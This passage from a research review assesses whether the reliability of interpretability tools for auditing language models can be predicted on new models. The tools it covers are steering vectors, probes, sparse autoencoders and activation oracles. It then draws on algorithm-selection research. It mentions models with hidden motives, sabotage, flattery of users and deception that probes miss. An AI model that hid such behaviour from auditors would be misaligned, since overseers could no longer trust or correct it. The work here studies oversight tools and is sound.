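| High | High | The concept is there in the output layer's format | Simple steering vectors work |

In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the nonlinear network could continue sequences such as days of the week with 91% accuracy from layer 5, while A_lin stayed at zero until layer 18. Billa has not tested the prediction that SAE features would succeed in such a case.

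The measurement works for the concept "continent." The concept's peak A_lin was 0.41 in Gemma-2-2B, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the peak was about 0.70 and the rise was 77 points.

The result for "parity", where the answer is "even" or "odd", is harder to interpret. In the paper's introduction, Billa reports a peak of 0.02 and uses parity as an example of a concept that A_lin correctly rules out. But in the detailed results for Gemma, the peak is 0.27. Billa's rule of thumb is that steering will probably work if the peak is above 0.1, yet steering had an effect of less than one point, and the discussion lists parity as a failure of the measurement.

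Billa found out why it didn't by passing the steering vector itself through the output layer. The target token ranked third out of about 256,000 tokens for "continent", but below 13,000th for parity. Gemma could sometimes produce the right answer, but the difference between its "even" and "odd" activations did not point towards the word "odd".

The other Gemma results also suggest that a low score is more informative than a high one. Steering changed the target's probability by less than one point for all eight concepts that had a peak below 0.05 and a recorded effect. Among the 12 concepts with a peak above 0.1, steering raised the probability by more than 10 points for five and by less than 4 points for another five. The group with the smaller increases included the distinction between plants and animals, which had the second-highest peak of all.

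### When the correlation disappears

Billa also compared steering across more varied tasks, including arithmetic, geography and analogies. The correlation was 0.18, not statistically significant (p = 0.54). These tasks differ in how many answers are possible, how many prompts share the target answer and how the prompts are worded. Billa considers these differences confounds and designed the matched pairs to remove them.

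That is a sensible way to test the theory, but an auditor can't choose concerns that come in matched pairs. Flattery, sabotage and hidden loyalties differ from each other at least as much as arithmetic and geography do. For an auditor deciding which of them a steering vector could handle, the result of 0.18 is probably more relevant than the 0.9. The 0.18 comes from few tasks, some with only three or four prompts for the target answer, so it doesn't show that A_lin is useless on varied tasks, but it gives no reason to rely on A_lin there.

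Even among the matched pairs, part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without the concepts whose peak was 0.1 or lower, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on the two Qwen models and Llama. The measurement may therefore work better on larger models. In the Pythia series, which has models of many sizes trained on the same data, the correlation with all concepts included rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 2.8 billion, and was still 0.86 at 6.9 billion. More concepts also became steerable as the models grew, which made differences between concepts easier to detect.

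There is a more basic problem, which is that the predictor and the outcome are partly the same measurement. Both use the output layer to score single tokens, and in the transformers A_lin rises above zero only in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where little computation remains. If the output layer reads a vector as "Asia", adding that vector just before the output layer will make "Asia" more likely almost automatically. Billa presents this as the reason the method works. With C for the output step, h for an activation and d for the steering vector,

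C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

This is a good explanation, but it means that we can infer little from the high correlation about behaviours that develop over many tokens, such as deception, because they have no single right token for A_lin to count. When Billa tested refusal in a small Llama model, he had to use a different predictor, which measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It tracked the steering effect across eight layers, but it is a separate method with much less evidence behind it.

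A_lin also tracks the model's accuracy. On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, A_lin was at most 0.17 on each of the five varied tasks. It therefore partly measures whether the model answers correctly, which anyone can check from its outputs, so accuracy on the same prompts would be a fair black-box baseline.

Two of Billa's models, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. Mamba's peak A_lin was close to its accuracy on every task. On sequences, for example, its peak A_lin was 0.77 and it completed 77% correctly. Neither model could do arithmetic, and both scored zero. Billa did not steer either model, so these results show that A_lin can be computed on other architectures, but they don't show that it predicts anything there.

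A new tokenizer can also cause errors. Mistral-7B's tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit, and Billa's code checked the marker instead of the digit until the code was corrected. A user who missed this kind of error on a new model could conclude that arithmetic can't be steered.

### Choosing the layer

People often steer in the middle of a network. For Billa's five varied tasks, A_lin was zero halfway through Gemma, and steering there did almost nothing. With the final layer excluded, the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.6% of the best effect found by searching all layers. In another test, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at the recommended layer made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while steering at the middle layer did not change its answers.

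A much simpler rule, always steering at Gemma's second-to-last layer, does nearly as well. It would have given 79% to 100% of the best effect on the same five tasks. Steering does not always need a late layer, though, since in Billa's test of refusal it already worked from the middle of the network.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layer to steer. A linear probe distinguished target answers from others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a classifier can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, whether or not the model uses that direction.

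### How consistent the examples are

A different kind of test uses the examples that a steering vector is built from. Each example consists of a question, an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The vector μ is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. It summarises the individual differences well if they all point roughly the same way, but may describe none of them if they point in many directions.

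*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured this agreement in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences agreed with μ and where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along μ.

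Braun then tried to make steering more reliable by changing the prompts used to build the vector, for example by adding instructions or worked examples. The seven prompt versions sometimes produced vectors pointing in almost unrelated directions, but none worked clearly better than the others. They also mostly succeeded and failed on the same question sets, which suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer in this model no matter how the prompts are written.

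Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, including seven on safety and five on truthfulness. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances within each kind, so the ratio is high when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute this ratio, and the other half to measure how steadily the model's preference shifted as steering got stronger. Across datasets and layers, the ratio's correlation with this steadiness was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of the six models.

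This is better evidence for an auditor than the A_lin results, because the datasets cover more relevant behaviours and were not matched in pairs, and the predictor does not use the output layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction of a concept. The ratio was high when μ pointed close to that direction, which may explain why it predicts steering. But all the tests on real data used multiple-choice questions, scored by the model's preference between two options. A vector that shifts those preferences may still have little effect on free text, or make it less fluent.

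### Reading an SAE's weights

SAE features can also serve as steering vectors, but each needs a suitable strength. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict that strength from the SAE's weights alone. Some features have many neighbours in the dictionary with similar directions, and adding one of these features to the activations also partly activates its neighbours. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, a lower strength should be enough.

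The researchers selected 75 to 300 features related to refusal for each combination of model, layer and SAE. They steered with each feature at increasing strengths on 100 prompts, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They then compared this with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. (The geometry needs no run of the model, but selecting the features did.)

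In Gemma-2-9B, features in crowded regions needed less strength (ρ = −0.55 at layer 20). The relationship was weaker in Gemma-2-2B at the same layer (−0.29), weaker still in Llama-3.1-8B (about −0.2), and absent at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, near the output. Across five Gemma conditions and one Llama condition, the geometry ranked an easy feature ahead of a hard one 61% to 82% of the time. It did not predict how much strength a feature needed, since the cross-validated R² was near zero in four Gemma conditions and clearly negative in the fifth.

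On Qwen3-8B the relationship reversed. Features that never reached the threshold were in more crowded regions than those that did, and among those that did, crowding made no difference. A user who had learned on Gemma to pick crowded features would have picked the wrong ones on Qwen. Khan and colleagues suspect that the way the Qwen SAE was trained caused the reversal. A predictor that works on one model needs to be validated again on the next, just as the tool does.

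The refusal counts are also rough, because the keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. The researchers argue that their figures therefore understate the true relationship. They studied only refusal and did not measure side effects.

### Watching the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the model start writing before they predicted whether steering would work. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. Another model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). Only 11–23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and steering method.

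To predict the label, they steer the model for up to six tokens, then run the same tokens through it without steering and compare the activations from the two runs at several layers. The comparison shows, for instance, whether the change caused by steering still points along the steering vector a few layers later. A classifier made of many small decision trees makes the prediction from these comparisons.

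The researchers scored the classifier by macro-F1, which averages over the three outcomes and equals 1 if every prediction is right. For vectors built from average differences, the score was about 0.80 on concepts the classifier had seen in training and 0.72 on 30 new concepts. For vectors taken from a trained probe, it was 0.68–0.74 on seen concepts and 0.65–0.69 on new ones. The classifier recognised 87–93% of over-steered answers but often mistook successful answers for under-steered ones.

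The classifier's predictions are accurate enough to save a lot of computing. Trying only the 20 strengths with the highest predicted chance of success found a successful one about 98% as often as trying every strength on every prompt, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The method is less useful for deciding whether to build a tool, because it needs a finished steering vector and a classifier trained on many labelled answers.

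The best steering strengths did not carry over between models. For probe-based vectors, the useful range in Llama was more than 20 times smaller than in the other two models. The relative difficulty of steering different concepts was more stable. Surface features such as emojis were the hardest to steer in all three models with both methods, while discourse habits such as asking a clarifying question were slightly easier than personas and topics.

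### Probes, SAEs and activation oracles

No comparable test for probes can tell a developer, without labels from the new setting, how reliable a probe will be. The closest equivalent comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, who trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement in Llama 3.3 70B. They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe for one kind would work on another (R² = 0.98), using a weighted cosine between the two probes' directions:

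cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the directions, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Weighting by Σ reduces the influence of directions along which the activations barely vary. An ordinary cosine gave an R² of only 0.56.

To compute this, however, the user needs w_B, a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind. Anyone with those examples could test the old probe on them directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining why probes fail than for predicting whether they will. It helps explain why probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at detecting answers that a model had changed to please the user. That failure also depended on the model's chat training, since the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it (0.5 is chance).

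The most obvious quick test of a probe, its accuracy on held-out examples from familiar datasets, can be misleading. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data but at most 0.918 on datasets left out of training, and the ranking of probe types changed from one dataset to another. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares safety probes on nine models. On familiar data, a probe built from average differences over several layers scored below the best single-layer probe in every model. On benchmarks left out of training, the multi-layer probe scored higher in 46 of 63 comparisons, so a developer who chose between the two using familiar data would usually have chosen the worse one.

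Some of this variation comes from the behaviour. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that matching a probe to the type of deception could improve detection much more than using one probe for all types. That helps only if the auditor knows which type to expect. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) warns that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model represents a property along a simple direction. The paper proposes further checks, but for image models.

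The standard quality scores for SAEs predict little about how well they steer. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted how well 13 SAEs would work against jailbreaks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports only a weak association across 90 SAEs between how interpretable their features are and how well they steer (τ = 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings). It calls for indicators that predict steering performance across models.

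For activation oracles, the nearest equivalent to such a test is a confidence score for each answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked four oracles to name secret words that models had been trained to hint at but never write. The oracles' own confidence ratings were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a usable score.

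The best score came from giving the oracle the 20 possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. This separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92–0.96 and raised accuracy from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B. But an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no list of possible answers.

In principle, a developer could estimate an oracle's accuracy on a new model by averaging these confidence scores over many unlabelled prompts. The scores would have to be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With 20 repeated answers at the default setting, the average calibration error ranged from 6 to 18 percentage points across oracles, so the estimate could be off by that much. Five labelled secret words were enough to reduce the error, but a planted secret word is a much simpler target than a behaviour nobody planted.

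The choice of layer mattered more than the scoring method. An oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which has a hybrid attention design, was right 41% of the time when it read activations three-quarters of the way through the network and 6% of the time when it read them halfway through. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths tested was a quarter of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues found these depths by testing each one against known secrets.

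### Predicting reliability on an unseen model

The table compares what the main studies predict with what their tests held out.

| Study | What it predicts | Models | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Concepts and layers for steering | 5 in the main test | Correlation within each model, and between some pairs of models |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Datasets and layers for steering | 6 | New questions from the same datasets |
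| Khan and colleagues | Ease of steering with SAE features | 4 | Correlation within each model, and held-out features in Gemma |
| Fan and colleagues | Outcome for a prompt and strength | 3 | New prompts and new concepts |
| Ying and colleagues | Transfer of a probe to another kind of lie | 1 in the main test | Pairs of datasets |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Whether a single oracle answer is right | 4 | Known secret words |

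None of these studies fits a predictor on some models and uses it to forecast a tool's error rate on another. Billa comes closest, finding that A_lin measured in Gemma-2-2B predicted which concepts would steer well in Qwen-7B (ρ = 0.85) and Llama-8B (0.88). The lowest correlation between any two models was 0.64. This is evidence that concepts that are easy to steer in one small model tend to be easy to steer in another. It also means measuring A_lin on the new model may add little, since a score from an old model did almost as well.

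A rank correlation also leaves out the level of performance, so an auditor can't use the order of the concepts to work out how often a tool fails. Steering towards a continent had an effect of 20 points in Gemma and 77 in Llama. Llama's A_lin was higher too, but by less than a factor of two, so scaling the Gemma result in proportion would have predicted an effect of about 34 points in Llama.

Billa gives averages for each Pythia model, which allows a small direct check. The table shows the average peak A_lin and the average rise in the target's probability over the same 23 concepts.

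| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak A_lin | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average steering effect (points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

If A_lin could rank models, the steering effect would rise from left to right. But the second-smallest model had the largest effect, and the rank correlation across the five models is only 0.4. Five models are far too few to settle the question, since even a rank correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance on a two-sided test. Adding more concepts doesn't help, because the sample size here is the number of models.

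Choosing between tools on a new model is no easier. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, vectors built from average differences succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for probe-based vectors. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe-based vectors did better, at 18.4% compared with 16.1%. The best tool may therefore depend on the base language model. But these figures are averages over every strength the researchers tried, and the range of strengths differed between methods, so a different choice of strengths could have changed the order. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the best and worst ways of getting a confidence score were the same on all four oracles.

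Two other studies do make predictions about whole models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits curves to measurements on small models designed with human-readable concepts built in, then extends the curves to a model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four interpretability measures were close to the forecast, and the fourth was better than forecast. This is evidence that such measures can be predicted before testing, but only for a larger model of the same design. The measures also describe the built-in concepts rather than a tool's ability to find hidden behaviour.

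*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses the shape of a network's activations to predict which of two pretrained networks will support a better linear probe on unfamiliar data. It makes no prediction when the difference is within the measurement error. A developer would want a similar test for a lie detector, but Bhattarai and Alhanai note that researchers have mostly studied such measures in image models.

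Measurements from earlier sections don't provide such a test either. A base model's perplexity may help predict how hard its written reasoning will be to monitor, but this applies to chain-of-thought monitors, not to tools that use activations. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score needs no labels from the target, but it is nearly the same for every target.

To test a predictor properly, researchers would run the same tools on many models, fit the predictor on all but one, and forecast the tools' error rates on the model left out. The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that each tool's error rate will match its average on the other models. The models would also need to differ from each other in training and architecture as much as a frontier model differs from the open ones. A predictor that works across five small transformers could still fail outside that group, as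 the SAE geometry did on Qwen.

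## What does research on algorithm selection suggest about choosing a tool?

Computer scientists often have several programs that do the same job, none of which is best on every case. Research on how to choose between them, called algorithm selection, began in the 1970s and covers logic puzzles, numerical optimisation and machine learning. Researchers can often test their selection methods on hundreds or thousands of cases, far more than there are AI models on which to test interpretability tools. Even so, these methods often work on familiar kinds of case and fail on new ones.

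### Rice's framework

In 1976 John Rice divided algorithm selection into four parts, and the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* shows them in a diagram. Someone measures features f(x) of a problem x and applies a rule S to them to pick an algorithm A. Running A on x gives a performance p(A, x). Researchers often call the features meta-features, and they call a program that applies the rule a selector.

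| Rice's term | Example from logic puzzles | Equivalent for interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | One puzzle | One model together with one auditing task |
| Features | Number of variables and constraints | Architecture, size, tokenizer, results of cheap tests |
| Algorithms | Puzzle-solving programs | Probes, SAEs, activation oracles and other tools |
| Performance | Time to a solution | Measured reliability, such as the share of hidden behaviours found |

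COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, a page by a network of researchers in the field, defines the goal as finding the selector s that optimises

E_(i∼D) m(i, s(i))

Here i is a problem, D is the distribution that problems come from, s(i) is the algorithm the selector picks, m is that algorithm's performance and E is the average over D. A selector is therefore good or bad only for a particular mix of problems, and one trained on small open models is optimised for them. The survey suggests that a rule that generalises well may be a better choice than the one with the best measured performance.

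The comparison with algorithm selection works less well for features, the properties a selector uses to choose. A logic puzzle is fully visible before anyone tries to solve it, so a selector can measure any property that might matter. On AuditBench, the best tool depended on the hidden behaviour, which an auditor doesn't know. A selector for auditors would have to rely on properties of the model and on the auditor's guess about what to look for.

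Performance is also harder to define. A solver's running time is a single number, but researchers judge explanations by several criteria. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that opposite explanations of the same model output can score best under different criteria. If so, a selector's choice of tool depends partly on the criterion used to train it.

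### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People often justify algorithm selection by the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published for machine learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimisation in 1997. In the optimisation version, an algorithm tries inputs one at a time, looking for one where a function f has a good value. For any two algorithms a_1 and a_2 that never try the same input twice, and any number of tries m,

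Σ_f P(d | f, m, a_1) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a_2)

where d is the list of values found so far and the sum covers every possible function between two finite sets. If every possible function counts equally, all such algorithms do equally well on average.

For example, suppose each of two boxes may or may not contain a prize. There are four possible arrangements. Opening the left box first finds a prize in two of them, and so does opening the right box first. But if the left box always contains a prize in practice, opening it first is better. The theorem is still true, but it gives weight to arrangements that never occur.

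Decker (2025), in *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems*, writes that the theorem rules out any single recommendation algorithm being best for all users. This is a loose reading, because the theorem doesn't establish anything about any actual group of users. The measurements Decker cites are better evidence. In a comparison of five algorithms on six news websites, recommending popular articles was the best method on one site, with a precision of 0.56, and the worst on another, with a precision of 0.01.

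Real language models are a tiny, unusual subset of all possible functions, since they learn from similar text by similar methods. The theorems therefore don't rule out that one interpretability tool is best on every model anyone will build. We need experiments to find out whether the best tool changes from model to model.

The machine-learning version does matter for selectors, because a selector is itself a learned predictor. If every possible relation between features and performance were equally likely, a selector's predictions for new cases would be no better than guesses. Anyone who builds a selector has to assume that models with similar features suit similar tools, and only tests on new models can show whether that assumption is right.

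### How much a selector can gain

Researchers compare a selector with two reference points. The single best method is the one with the highest average performance over all cases, used every time. The best method per case is an imaginary perfect selector. With I as the set of cases, |I| as their number and p(i, a) as the performance of method a on case i, Decker gives these definitions:

P_single = max_a (1/|I|) Σ_i p(i, a)

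P_per case = (1/|I|) Σ_i max_a p(i, a)

The share of the gap that a selector closes is

(P_selector − P_single) / (P_per case − P_single)

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tries two tools on 100 cases. Tool A succeeds on 55, and tool B succeeds on 35, including 15 where A fails. Always using A would succeed on 55% of cases, and using the best tool for each case would succeed on 70%. A selector uses A by default but switches to B on 20 cases, which gains 9 successes and loses 3. It therefore succeeds on 61% of cases and closes (61 − 55)/(70 − 55) = 40% of the gap. A selector that succeeded on only 52% would score −20%, meaning the auditor would have done better to always use A.

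Chance can make this gap look larger than it is. Suppose that 12 tools each have a 50% chance of success on every case, and that researchers run each tool 16 times per case, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs. The highest score for each case will average about 70%. That 20-point gap is entirely due to chance, so no selector could close any of it. Researchers can check for this by picking the best tool for each case using half of the runs and measuring its success in the other half.

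Selectors trained on real data often close only part of the gap, and the result depends on the measure. Decker trained one to choose a recommendation algorithm for each user. It averaged 0.143 across five datasets on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for the single best algorithm. A version whose only information about the algorithms was their past results scored 0.144, so adding descriptions of their code and design did not improve the average score.

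In *Explainable Model-specific Algorithm Selection for Multi-Label Classification*, Kostovska, Doerr and colleagues (2022) trained selectors on 38 datasets to choose among eight algorithms, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. When they measured performance by AUROC, the better selector had a macro-F1 score of 0.288 for predicting the best algorithm, compared with 0.142 for always predicting the same one. But its choices achieved an AUROC very similar to that of using either of two algorithms on every dataset, because the best algorithm was often only slightly ahead. On four of the other five measures, the selectors' choices greatly improved performance. The test was slightly too easy because the researchers had picked the eight algorithms using results from all 38 datasets, including the one left out.

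### From SATzilla to fixed portfolios

The best-known early success is SATzilla, which chooses among solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. It first runs one or two solvers briefly, because many formulas are easy. If they fail, it measures the formula's features, predicts how long each solver would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. In the 2007 solver competition, SATzilla won three gold medals against the individual solvers.

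Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) then created ASlib, a library of test data that lets researchers compare selectors without rerunning every algorithm. Researchers held competitions on such data in 2015 and 2017, the second of which scored selectors by the gap they closed. Pereira, dos Santos and Carvalho (2021), in *Evaluating Meta-Feature Selection for the Algorithm Recommendation Problem*, list 28 ASlib datasets with 100 to 9,714 problems each, 21 of which have more than 500. They found that simple statistical filters could remove over 80% of the features on average without a significant loss of accuracy. Measuring more properties of a model therefore doesn't guarantee a better selector.

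A feature can also be the result of a trial run. Pfahringer, Bensusan and Giraud-Carrier proposed this in 2000 and called it "landmarking". They ran several simple learning algorithms on a new dataset and used their accuracy to predict which more compute-intensive algorithm would do best. If a linear classifier does well, for example, the classes are probably easy to separate, and a complex method may be unnecessary. Billa's A_lin is a landmark because it uses one reading of the activations, which takes little compute, to predict the result of an intervention that takes more.

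Auto-sklearn, a program that automatically chooses and tunes machine-learning methods, originally used features of each dataset to guide its search, but later largely stopped using them. *Benchmarking AutoML for regression tasks on small tabular data in materials design* describes how the original version worked. The program's developers had found good settings for 140 datasets and described each dataset by 38 features. Given a new dataset, the program found the most similar old ones, 25 by default, and started its search from the settings that had worked best on them.

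For Auto-sklearn 2.0, Feurer and colleagues replaced this lookup with a portfolio, a fixed list of settings that the program tries on every new dataset. They built the list one setting at a time, always adding the one that most improved the list's best results across many earlier datasets. A setting could be added because it worked where the others failed, even if its average performance was poor. In tests on 39 datasets, version 2.0 did substantially better in 10 minutes than the first version did in an hour. They changed other parts of the program too, so the improvement wasn't all due to the portfolio, but removing the 38 features evidently did little harm.

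### Selectors on new kinds of problem

*The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin, 2025) argues that many published successes of selectors come from tests that were too easy. It examines a popular set of optimisation problems with 24 classes, each containing many variants of one function, for example with the minimum moved. Researchers often train a selector on some variants from every class and test it on the rest.

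The experiment demonstrates the problem with 15 variants of each class and five algorithms. One selector got standard features. Another got arbitrary statistics, such as the average sine of the function's values, which reveal the class but are useless for choosing an algorithm. A third got only the class name. The table shows how often each selector ranked a pair of algorithms in the wrong order.

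| Selector | Errors on new variants of familiar classes |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Average ranking of the algorithms | 30% |
| Arbitrary statistics | 13% |
| Standard features | 10% |
| Name of the class | 5% |

The selector given only the name had memorised which algorithms do well on each class. On a class absent from training, all the selectors except the random one did about equally well, so selecting with the standard features was no better than using the average ranking.

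Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, trained a selector on one collection of problems and tested it on others. They used two academic collections, plus a set of robot-movement problems and a set of drone path-planning problems, with eight algorithms and 62 features. They compared the selector with a baseline that always picked the algorithm with the best average performance in training.

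Most selectors failed to beat this baseline on a new collection. One exception was a selector trained on one of the academic collections. On drone problems with six dimensions (six numbers to optimise), it beat the baseline by up to 0.8, on a scale from 0 (always picking the worst algorithm) to 1 (always picking the best). But this advantage fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 when the researchers rescaled the data before computing the features. Nobody could have known beforehand which pair of collections and which scaling would work.

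Some selectors almost always chose the same algorithm. One trained on the other academic collection did so 90% of the time, and one trained on drone problems did so 96% of the time. Always choosing one algorithm is sensible if it performs best in most of the training cases, but it doesn't help when the new cases favour a different one. In the robot problems, increasing the number of dimensions alone changed which algorithm was best. One was clearly best with six dimensions, another with 12, and a third with 18 or more.

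When Cenikj and colleagues trained selectors on a mixture of all four collections, every selector beat the baseline. This suggests that developers should train on as many kinds of case as they can. But the test problems came from the same four collections, so the result doesn't show that the selectors would work on a fifth. The robot and drone sets also contain 100 random variants of each setting. If similar variants were in both training and testing, the selectors may have benefited from the shortcut that Petelin describes.

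Newer work also finds this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), predictions for functions left out of training had a median R² of −0.16 or lower in every condition, which is worse than always guessing the average. The paper warns that diverse training problems may not be enough, because a selector can still rely on information that doesn't affect the algorithms. For example, a selector for interpretability tools might identify Qwen models by their vocabulary size and pick the tool that did well on Qwen before.

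Scores for choosing pretrained models have a similar problem. These scores estimate which model will do best on a new task after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning any of them. *How Stable Are Transferability Metrics Evaluations?* (Agostinelli et al., 2022) compared several such scores under 715,000 variations of the experimental setup. Even small variations changed which score looked best, and no score was best in every situation studied. Averaging over many experiments gave more stable conclusions, but that requires many models and tasks.

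### Automatic recommendation of explanation methods

Some researchers have built systems that recommend explanation methods. Most are for classifiers and choose among methods that score each part of an input by its importance. The systems either test the candidate methods on the user's model or predict the best one from earlier cases.

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, which takes the testing approach. The user specifies the kind of explanation needed and how much weight to give qualities such as stability, faithfulness to the model and brevity. AutoXAI then runs the suitable methods with many settings, scores the explanations and ranks the results. The researchers demonstrated it on diabetes prediction and spam detection.

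For the diabetes predictions, AutoXAI compared LIME, which fits a simple formula around each prediction, with SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. On one dataset, LIME did better whether explanations used one, three or five features. On the other, SHAP did better for explanations with five features but worse for shorter ones. The recommended tool can therefore depend on the dataset and the length of the explanation. AutoXAI also cut the time for one stability measurement from 488 seconds to 1.2 seconds by stopping early and reusing calculations, with little change in the score.

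*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from images to text. The system chooses among 11 methods for explaining why a language model matched a social media post to a fact-checked claim. Five people marked the words that justified each match, which gave 512 usable pairs. The system scored each method by averaging its faithfulness to the model and its plausibility, meaning agreement with the people's markings. It recommended occlusion, which scored 0.819.

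That recommendation depended mainly on plausibility. Most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, while plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. On faithfulness alone, a variant of SHAP would have ranked slightly above occlusion (0.967 versus 0.963). An auditor would probably care more about faithfulness, since a model with a hidden motive may have used words that no person would mark. The faithfulness measure is also indirect, as in the image benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues.

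Systems of this kind run every candidate on the new model, so they don't have to generalise to it from other models. But they need a quality score they can compute on that model. For a tool that searches for hidden behaviours, this again requires known answers.

A different system, also called AutoXAI, does learn from earlier cases. It finds the previously tested dataset most similar to the new one and recommends a method based on those results. According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Unlocking AI Explainability with AutoXAI*, its recommendation matched the best method on 19 of 21 datasets, while any single method was best on only five to seven. This is the most encouraging result for automatic recommendation, but it is second-hand and concerns models of tabular data, where a developer can easily collect many past cases.

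There is less evidence for other proposals. *Neuro-Bridge-X*, a system for diagnosing leukaemia from images of blood cells, weights four explanation methods differently for each image. Its developers examined the weights on five images, which can show that the weights vary but not that varying them improves the explanations. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users can say what puzzles them but don't know which technique would help. They propose that language models choose a technique based on the user's question, and give an example of how this might work. Such a system could help an auditor who doesn't know the tools, but it would still need evidence about which ones are reliable on the model being audited.

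### Too few models to train a selector

To train a selector for interpretability tools, researchers would need results for several tools on many models. The table shows how many tools and models the main language-model benchmarks cover.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned variants | Base models with tool results | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61 | 2 | OLMo, Gemma |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 1 | Llama |
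| Zhong and colleagues | 720 | 1 | Gemma |
| Mueller and colleagues | None | 4 | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-2 |
| All, without repeats | 837 | 7 | 5 |

The 837 variants with planted behaviours come from only four base models in three families. Adding the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues brings the total to seven base models in five families, all dense transformers. Some studies cover more models (Armstrong and colleagues used 11) but test few kinds of tool. Research on images also covers few models. For example, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers eight methods but only six architectures.

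By comparison, Kostovska and colleagues had 38 datasets, which is a small number for this field. *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (Garouani, 2025) compares selectors using 400 datasets and the results of four million trained models. The interpretability benchmarks also use different tasks and scores, so researchers can't simply combine their results into one training set.

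Fine-tuned variants don't solve the problem. Variants of one base model share its architecture, size, tokenizer and original training, so in Petelin's terms they all belong to one class. A selector trained on Pando's 720 organisms couldn't learn what happens when one of these features changes, because each feature has the same value in all 720.

A standard formula for grouped data shows how little the extra variants add. If there are n variants in total and m for each base model, the number of independent cases they are worth when estimating a tool's average score is

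n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

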